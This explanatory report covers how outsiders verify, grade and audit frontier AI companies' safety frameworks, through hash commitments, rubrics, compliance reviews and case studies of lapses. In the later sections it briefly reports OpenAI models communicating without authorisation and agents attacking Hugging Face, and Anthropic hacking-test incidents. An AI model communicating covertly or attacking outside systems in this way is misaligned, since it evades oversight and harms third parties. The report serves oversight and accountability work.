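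The lack of a public document also doesn't prove that a company has no framework. A company that has signed the EU's Code might have given one to the AI Office without publishing it. This could satisfy the Code but wouldn't keep the Seoul promise to publish. A careful reviewer would search the company's website in the company's own language and ask the company and any relevant regulator. If they found nothing, they would report that they had found no published framework as of the date of the search.

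### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework, but Chinese developers have made other safety promises. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams. A July 2025 update added a promise to strengthen assessments of misuse in "frontier fields", and five companies signed for the first time.

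These are general pledges that many companies share. An outsider can't learn from them which ability would make DeepSeek hold back a model, or what safeguards it would then add.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but it hasn't disclosed the evaluations. A survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

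The Chinese government also holds filings. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination. Zhang and colleagues consider these rules a foundation for managing catastrophic risk but say they mainly address harmful content and security. Passing the assessment therefore does not prove that a developer has a safety framework.

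In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that comes much closer. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. They meant it as a model for other developers, so a reviewer should credit it to a company only if that company has adopted it.

### Proving that an unpublished framework exists

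An archive of a public document has to show that nobody has altered the copy. ConductAtlas records when it captured a policy, signs the record and stores a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash stays the same unless the file changes, and changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. ConductAtlas uses the SHA-256 method, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

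A company can use the same method for a framework it wants to keep private, for instance because it describes how the company protects its model weights. Suppose Larkmoor wants to be able to prove next year that its framework existed today:

1. It finalises the file, including the version number, the effective date, the models it covers and the names of the people who approved it.
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and puts it in front of the text.
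3. It calculates the hash of the salt and text together, and publishes the hash through a service that it doesn't control and that records the time.
4. It stores the salt and the exact file, since even saving the file again in another format would change the hash.
5. Next year, it gives both to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

In symbols, Larkmoor publishes

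$$c = H(s \,\|\, m)$$

where *m* is the text, *s* is the salt, the two bars mean that one follows the other, and *H* is the hash function. If the auditor gets the same *c*, the text existed by the recorded time and nobody has changed it since.

The salt prevents guessing. Suppose a rival has Larkmoor's template and lacks only one number, the percentage of weapons requests the filter must stop. Without a salt, the rival could fill in each whole number from 1 to 100, hash all the versions and see which one matches. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would also have to guess one number out of about 10^77. The salt should have a fixed length so that Larkmoor can't later claim that the first few words of the text were part of the salt.

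Larkmoor can also salt and hash each chapter separately, then publish a hash of the list of chapter hashes. It could later publish the chapter on capability thresholds, with that chapter's salt and the full list of hashes, while keeping the security chapter private.

### What the hash leaves open

Larkmoor could cheat by preparing several frameworks. It writes four versions, which require the filter to stop 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% of weapons requests, and publishes a hash of each on a different website. When tests show that the filter stops 96%, Larkmoor gives the auditor the 95% version and doesn't mention the two stricter ones. The hash and timestamp are genuine, but Larkmoor chose which requirement to present after seeing the test result.

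To prevent this, a regulator or industry body could keep a single public register and recognise only the hashes in it. Larkmoor would number each entry, state when that version takes effect and include the hash of the previous entry, so that nobody could remove an entry unnoticed. The auditor would ask to see every version on the register, and would find all four texts if Larkmoor had entered them.

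The company might also refuse to hand over the file or claim to have lost the salt. It could remove both obstacles by depositing the file and salt with a regulator or another trusted party at the start.

A hash also can't show that a framework is in force. Larkmoor's lawyers could register an impressive text while the engineers work from a different one. The auditor can ask several engineers for the copy they use and compare it with the registered file, then check the minutes for a record of its approval.

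The public also can't tell from the hash whether the framework is any good or whether anyone follows it, because even a blank page would produce an equally convincing string of characters. Until the auditor has read the file, the public knows only that Larkmoor has committed to some file.

### Checking software that outsiders cannot see

A related technique, remote attestation, can provide evidence about a safeguard that is running. Some computer processors can calculate a hash of the software they load and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If an auditor has already examined Larkmoor's filter, a customer's computer could compare the signed hash with the hash of the version the auditor examined. A match would show that the machine that signed the hash had loaded the same filter, without revealing the filter's code to the customer.

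The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and the result applies only to that machine. Larkmoor could still send its largest customers' requests to other machines without the filter. The auditor would need to trace every route to the model, or arrange for the model to work only on machines that pass the check.

The same type of hardware could support a privacy-preserving audit. The company's model would run on the auditor's test questions inside a protected part of the processor, and only the score would come out. This would prevent the company from training its model on the questions and the auditor from copying the weights. But both sides would still need assurance that the company had supplied the model it sells.

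Hashing and archiving public policies is already practical, as ConductAtlas shows, but verifying a whole company is much harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits able to rule out significant deception by the company weren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot projects. For confidential material, they suggested borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggested newer methods, such as having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share. An auditor who relies on such a summary needs some way to check that it doesn't omit the fact that a safeguard is missing.

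## Grading what a framework commits the company to

Once reviewers have the right version of the right document, they can start working out what it obliges the company to do. Researchers have approached this by listing what a good framework should contain, grading each item, and combining the grades. The results let outsiders compare companies and see whether a revision made a framework firmer or looser, but they depend on many small judgements about how to interpret the wording and weight the items.

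### An early rubric

When only four companies had published frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading them from A to F on seven criteria. The rubric, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also lists 21 indicators for graders to look for.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would following the framework keep risk acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
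| | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| | Empowerment | Can the people responsible do their jobs? | Access to resources, autonomy |
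| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

A grader can't answer most of these questions from the text alone. Transparency is the main exception. Alaga and colleagues want graders to mark down wording that could leave two readers with different ideas of what the company has promised.

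"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to use its rubric. In a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts, each person grades every criterion and the organisers average the results. This is the cheapest method but leaves little room for discussion. A Delphi study starts with the same survey, then shows the experts each other's anonymised reasons, brings them together in a workshop and lets them change their grades. It produces better-considered answers, though participants may defer to the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff, which takes longer and depends on the company's cooperation.

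Combining the seven grades is harder than it looks. Suppose an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, and a framework gets an A on everything except credibility and robustness, where it gets an F. Its average is 25/7, or about 3.6, which is between a C and a B. Yet the graders have found no reason to think that it would keep anyone safe. Alaga and colleagues therefore advise against a single overall grade. For anyone who needs one, they suggest multiplying the categories:

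$$\text{score} = (w_1 \times \text{effectiveness}) \times (w_2 \times \text{adherence}) \times (w_3 \times \text{assurance})$$

A zero for effectiveness now makes the whole score zero. But the weights *w* can't change the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same number. A grader who thinks effectiveness matters most would have to give it more influence another way, such as by squaring the effectiveness score.

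### Sixty-five criteria and 780 scores

In a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve published frameworks. They looked only at the frameworks because research papers and reports on individual models may describe something a company did once and has no duty to repeat. This also stopped companies that publish a lot from gaining an advantage.

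The 65 criteria come from the work of Campos and colleagues. Each of the twelve companies gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it addresses it moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better.

One researcher gave initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a company that disputes a score can check the reasoning behind it. But because the reviewers were checking existing scores, the study doesn't measure how much two people grading separately would disagree.

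| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
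| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's total is:

$$\frac{26 + 21 + 41 + 49}{4} = 34.25 \approx 34\%$$

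Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and would rank first if governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The 54% in the last row, triple the median score, is what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Matching the highest score in each dimension would give only about 38%, because the best practices are spread across many companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Amazon, for example, describes its security measures in nearly three pages, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

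### What almost every framework leaves out

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be to become unacceptable. xAI set the severity for malicious use at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for loss of control. No company described a proper process for choosing its tolerance, such as asking the public.

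Frameworks were even weaker on looking for unknown risks, where nine companies scored 0% and the other three scored 10%. OpenAI had done better in the first version of its framework, where it included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Seven frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, lacked internal audit, in which employees who don't manage a risk check that its controls work. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under the company's existing internal audit. It was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

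The gaps in governance and risk analysis probably have different causes. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and a company that combined the best practices in the twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance. The median score is 20%, so most companies have not adopted practices that are already available. The same combination would score only 39% on risk analysis, where some of the methods needed, such as a reliable way to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe, may not exist yet.

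### Grading two sentences

Larkmoor's original framework says that where a model shows concerning abilities, the company "may consider further safeguards as appropriate". Suppose the new version reads: "If the finished model answers more than half of our biology questions as well as a trained biologist, we will not release it until our filter stops 99% of weapons requests." A grader using the study's scale might mark the two like this:

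| Criterion | Original sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable capability threshold | 0%: names no ability or score | 75%: gives a score, but doesn't identify the questions |
| Measurable safeguard threshold | 0%: names no safeguard | 75%: gives a number, but not how hard the testers will try |
| Policy for holding back | 10%: hints at some action | 50%: covers release, but not development or models already on sale |
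| Reason to think the thresholds keep risk tolerable | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.5% | 50% |

Another grader might move some of these marks up or down a step, but would be unlikely to reverse the order.

Two companies have replaced firm commitments with optional ones when revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that its safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models, but in version 3.0 that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for monitoring its safeguards partly because of this change. xAI promised in its draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but wrote in its final version that it "may" do so.

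A sentence with a firm verb can still leave the company discretion over when it applies, so searching for "may" won't find all the discretion. Meta clearly committed to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe, the promise wouldn't apply. Many companies set their thresholds at "meaningful" help for an attacker without saying how much help is meaningful. Others promise to develop a plan, which they can do without carrying it out. For each sentence, the grader should try to describe an event that would clearly break it, and if none comes to mind, treat the sentence as a weak commitment.

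Even careful graders can struggle to decide how much credit a hedged commitment deserves. On the policy for halting development, xAI scored 50% for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI plainly promised to halt development at its Critical level, but it also scored 50% because it hadn't said what would happen to models already in use. Outsiders need the graders' reasons as well as the scores to know which company would have to stop.

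### A firm promise can be a bad one

If Larkmoor changed 99% to 60% in its new sentence, the promise would be just as definite and get about the same score. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes the right processes, and acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the processes were any good. A company could score well with a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with a promise of an audit by people who lacked the expertise to do one.

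Because the scores cover only the text, a company that breaks detailed promises can outscore one that has excellent safeguards but describes them in little detail. Stelling and colleagues still think a low score is informative, because they chose practices they believe a company should describe in public. They also call their standard aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean the company does a third of what safety requires.

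Grades also go out of date when a company changes its policy. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and gave it 50% on halting development, partly because that version committed Anthropic to pause training. Anthropic has since replaced that commitment, so the 34% score does not apply to its current policy.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer frameworks, including Anthropic's version 3.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and one that Meta published in April 2026. Safety frameworks are one of six subjects in the index. Seven experts shared the grading, using evidence collected up to 3 June. For frameworks, they used the same four dimensions as SaferAI and drew on evidence it supplied, but each expert decided how much weight to give each dimension. The institute averages the grades and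 keeps individual ones confidential, so a reader can't trace a grade to a particular clause.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Index: safety framework | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | Not graded | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

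Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts ranked Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues had seen the same difference in earlier rankings, which they attributed to other graders counting things outside the framework, such as safety research and reports on individual models. That helps explain Google DeepMind's much larger lead in the index's overall grades. It explains the framework grades less well, because the experts were asked to judge the same four dimensions.

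Weighting probably accounts for some of the difference. In the study, Meta did better on risk analysis and governance, and Google DeepMind did better on safeguards. If safeguards counted for 40% instead of 25%, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 22% to 21%. The institute's experts praised Google DeepMind for matching dangerous capabilities to security levels, and criticised Meta as inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta's new framework sets numerical thresholds for hacking tests but discloses none for chemical and biological tests.

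The original gap between Google DeepMind and Meta was also tiny. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising four of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would add about 1.5 points to its overall score, enough to overtake Meta. It is safer to treat the two as tied and look at where each is weak.

The index gives some credit for things other than a published framework. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) has a published framework, but the experts raised their grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams. Their D− is therefore not a grade for a poor framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the overall scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

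Graders can also read the same text differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions red-teaming and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute listed these as ways of identifying unknown risks, while Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI almost no credit for identifying such risks. The graders differed over what counts as unknown. A new way to break into OpenAI's systems is an unknown weakness, but it belongs to a category of danger that the company already tracks. Stelling and colleagues wanted a process for finding new categories.

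Readers may learn little from an average grade, such as Anthropic's B−, about the promise that matters most to them. The experts found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, but one of them judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by retreating from its promise to pause. For someone who cares mainly about whether a company will stop, that criterion is the best place to start, and the overall grade deserves little weight.

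### When flexibility is reasonable

Companies can reasonably respond to low grades by saying that their frameworks need room to change. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" that it will keep updating as it learns more about AI capabilities and safeguards. If nobody yet knows which test best detects a dangerous model, a company that commits to one test may have to either follow a bad rule or break its word.

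A framework can be useful without being strict. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they think it is much less suitable for one that outsiders are supposed to enforce. Current frameworks look more like the first kind, which is a problem for US states whose laws rely on companies' own promises.

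A company can keep some flexibility and still make promises that outsiders can check. Larkmoor might not know how to respond to an ambiguous test result, but it could write: "Within 14 days of an inconclusive result, the safety committee will decide whether to treat the threshold as crossed, and we will publish its reasons before release." The committee could decide either way, but Larkmoor would break its promise if the committee never met or the reasons never appeared, so a grader should give this sentence more credit than "may consider". It deserves less credit than a promise to hold the model back, because the committee could meet the deadline, publish its full reasons and still make a bad decision.

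A grader can apply the same principle to revisions, rewarding a company for explaining a change while still lowering its score for the commitment it removed. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their wording without a clear justification. Anthropic gave up far more when it dropped its promise to pause, but it published its reasons at length, so critics could argue with them.

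## Testing whether the company follows its framework

Larkmoor's new sentence scores well on wording whether or not anyone at the company follows it. To find out whether they do, an outsider needs a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues found almost no practical guidance on how to run one for an AI company, so they wrote some. Their advice is meant for voluntary reviews, but most of it would also suit the yearly audits that Illinois will require.

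### Six choices

The company and its reviewer have six things to settle. Homewood and colleagues offer three levels of ambition for each:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| From what sources? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
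| How do they assess compliance? | Grade the framework's own sentences | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens after a bad result? | No delay to any model | Some delays until the company complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
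| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential material, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review. Pairing the two kinds of firm provides both kinds of expertise, though it costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

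The choice of sources matters most. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show how it carries this out. Operational sources include interviews and watching people work, and technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A minimalist review of Larkmoor would find a safety committee with a sensible charter, but would probably miss the sales team switching off the filter, because that would not appear in board minutes.

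The choices also depend on each other. An evaluation firm can test little if it sees only organisation charts, and a list of controls is not much use without records to check it against.

Even under the comprehensive option, the company could avoid delaying a release. Homewood and colleagues would let it act only on the findings it agrees with, so Larkmoor could dispute an awkward finding and release its model on schedule. It would be safer to name someone else in advance, such as the board, to settle disputes.

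A yearly review gives staff time to tidy up before the reviewers arrive. The reviewers also have to compare each decision with the version of the framework in force at the time, since the company may have revised it several times during the year. If reviews happen before each major release instead, the tendency to tidy up helps, because it makes staff most careful when it matters most. However, companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a launch.

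### What a company gains and risks

People tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an auditor about problems they have kept from their managers. An audit also informs the company's board. It helps competitors too, since some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what other companies are doing.

The most serious drawback of outside review is the security risk. One study counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data at the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room.

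Outside reviews take up staff time and may be too expensive for small developers. Doing an internal review first and naming a single contact person would reduce the cost. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, so the company should choose a reviewer that sells it no other services. If a promise is too vague to test, the reviewer should list it as untestable so that the company can rewrite it.

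Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, a lawsuit or a fall in the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these seem riskier because a bonus that depends on a clean review gives staff another reason to hide a lapse.

### From a promise to a list of records

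Larkmoor promised to test each finished model before release. If the model scored above half on the biology questions, Larkmoor promised to delay the release until a filter screened every conversation. A reviewer can break these promises into true-or-false statements and list the records needed to check each one.

| Statement | Records |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor tested the same model that it released | A hash of the model file in the test log, and another from the live servers |
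| It had the results before it approved the release | The times on the results and on the signed approval |
| If the score was above half, the filter was on at launch | The launch log and the filter's settings that day |
| The filter has screened every conversation since | The servers' traffic log, the filter's own log and every change to its settings |

The first statement catches the engineers who ran the questions two months early, because the hashes won't match. The last catches the sales team.

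Homewood and colleagues give an example of a longer list of controls. To keep a safety case accurate after release, a company might appoint two people to monitor it, review its threat model every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of such controls. But Larkmoor could hold every meeting and never correct the safety case, so the reviewer should also compare it with the model now on sale.

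### How many records to check

Larkmoor releases only a few models a year, so a reviewer can check the first three statements for all of them. The fourth covers millions of conversations, so the reviewer may have to check only a sample.

If a proportion *p* of the records deviate from the promise, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records are all clean is:

$$P(\text{no deviations}) = (1-p)^n$$

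With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, the probability of finding no bypasses is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. If 5% or more of Larkmoor's conversations had bypassed the filter, there would be a less than 5% chance that a sample of 59 included none of them. Finding none therefore supports 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the probability is then 0.051.

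| To be 95% confident that the deviation rate is below | Clean records needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same for ten thousand conversations as for ten million, but they rise if the sample contains any deviations. With one deviation in 59 records, the true rate could be as high as 7.8%. To allow for one deviation and still rule out a rate of 5%, a reviewer has to draw 93 records. The reviewer must choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps drawing records until the result looks good will eventually get that result.

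The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer recognises every deviation in the sample. If the logs are so confusing that the reviewer misses half the deviations, then at a 5% deviation rate the reviewer would find none in a sample of 59 about 22% of the time. The reviewer would then need 119 records for the same confidence.

### When a clean sample means little

Suppose 30% of Larkmoor's conversations bypass the filter. The chance that a random sample of 59 records would include none of them is less than one in a billion. But if Larkmoor chooses the records itself, it can always pick 59 that went through the filter. The reviewer should therefore draw the sample, at random and from a complete list. One way to check that the list is complete is to compare it with records that another department keeps for its own purposes. If Larkmoor bills customers for 10 million conversations and the log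 holds 9 million, the reviewer can investigate the missing million.

A company acting in good faith can still produce an incomplete list, because its search can miss relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents during tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The incidents weren't necessarily breaches of Anthropic's framework.

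Sampling is also the wrong method if a single deviation could be catastrophic. Even if all 59 conversations sampled from 10 million were filtered, almost 500,000 others could be unfiltered, and an attacker may need only a few. Random samples can also miss a small group. If customers with the filter switched off account for 0.5% of conversations, a sample of 59 will include none of their conversations 74% of the time.

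For failures like this, the reviewer should check everything that could have caused one. Larkmoor may have millions of conversations but only a few dozen large accounts and a few hundred changes to the filter's settings. A reviewer could examine all of these accounts and changes, then send test requests through each account's route.

### Interviews and grades

A reviewer learns more by asking an engineer to demonstrate a task than by asking whether she follows the policy. At Larkmoor, the reviewer could ask an engineer to show how she would exempt a customer from the filter and to say whose permission she would need. If three engineers name three different people, the approval rule probably isn't working.

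Staff may also know things that never reached their managers. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026. Nobody escalated this, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A reviewer who read only reports to senior management would have missed the warning.

The reviewer then has to grade the findings. Homewood and colleagues mention a pass or fail for each commitment, or a scale of compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Neither shows how much a deviation matters, so it helps to ask separately whether it could have changed a decision or exposed someone to harm. If Larkmoor's safety officer signed a test log a day late, that is minor. Testing an earlier version of the model is material, because the result may not apply to the one on sale. Switching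 off the filter for large customers is serious even if none of them asked for anything dangerous. If the records are inconclusive, the grade should be "could not determine", because a pass would hide the missing evidence.

### Known lapses and how they came to light

Companies have found some lapses themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortcomings. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some specified test tasks without making the policy update that this arguably required. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The fourth shortcoming concerned the safety margin in one area.

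Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques matter more than the three-day delay, because testing without them can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline partly by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes evaluations worse. That is reasonable, but a reviewer should record when a company fixes a breach by relaxing the rule.

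Outsiders can spot a missing document without access to the company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the report on the model's tests and safeguards, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. Outsiders can't check a company's tests without the card, though a late or missing card doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

Outsiders can also compare a company's framework with the safety report it publishes for a model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. It argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI didn't appear to have.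 OpenAI called this a misreading, according to Nolan, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

A clarification published alongside the release it is used to justify is weak evidence of what the sentence originally meant. A reviewer with access could look for older emails or drafts showing how OpenAI's own staff had understood it. Without them, the fair grade is "could not determine". The question came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. The group campaigns on the issue, so a reviewer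 should check the evidence for each case.

Undefined terms caused similar trouble over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 and published a discussion of its risks 42 days later, on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines two clauses of the policy then in force:

- **Public deployment.** Anthropic had to publish such a discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Many of its launch partners, which included Apple and Microsoft, had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke this clause.
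- **Internal deployment.** Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The policy set no deadline for making that determination, so the post leaves the question open.

The first conclusion depends on what "publicly deploy" means, which the policy didn't define. But Anthropic treated the April release, which wasn't open to the general public either, as covered by the clause, so it is hard to see why the earlier release would be exempt. In version 3.4, the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes its determination.

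No outsider could have found the most serious of these lapses in public documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

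A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logging. A reviewer who sampled the logs would have found no problem, because the unfiltered conversations weren't in them. To find those conversations, the reviewer would first have had to list every route to the model.

Anthropic later had an AI model search everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and about 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If those 30 came from the 378, about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, because the sample was small. Staff would also have missed any misuse that the model didn't flag.

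The Next Web doesn't report that the gap breached Anthropic's policy. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for "sufficiently trusted users". The weak vetting and lack of logging would make it hard to argue that the contractors met that condition.

An outside tip revealed a second lapse in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks that route gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is reassuring, but its own monitoring hadn't flagged the problem.

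### Anthropic's yearly procedural review

Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission outside compliance reviews by May 2025. Under its current policy, Anthropic will commission one about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to publish the results, and it does not appear to have published any.

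A procedural reviewer can check whether Anthropic published a risk report every three to six months, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, and whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. The review doesn't cover whether the report was right. Anthropic's February 2026 report could have passed every procedural check, even though it rated the risk from the company's models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. The company corrected that rating to low in August.

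Even so, a published procedural review would be useful because it could show when Anthropic decided whether Mythos Preview posed significant additional risks, which outsiders can't tell from the public record.

### Internal audit and staff reports

Internal auditors know the company better than an outside firm does, but they depend on it for their jobs. An outside reviewer can use their work as a starting point, repeating some of their tests and checking whether managers fixed the faults they found. If the repeated tests give different results, the reviewer should rely much less on the rest of the auditors' work. Anthropic's policy requires both regular internal reviews and a yearly outside review.

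Staff reports can reveal rare deviations that sampling misses. A random sample is unlikely to include the one account whose filter Larkmoor switched off, but the engineer who switched it off can report it.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports but also carries out and interprets the policy, so staff can instead send them to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. The company must investigate each report, document its findings and update the board every quarter.

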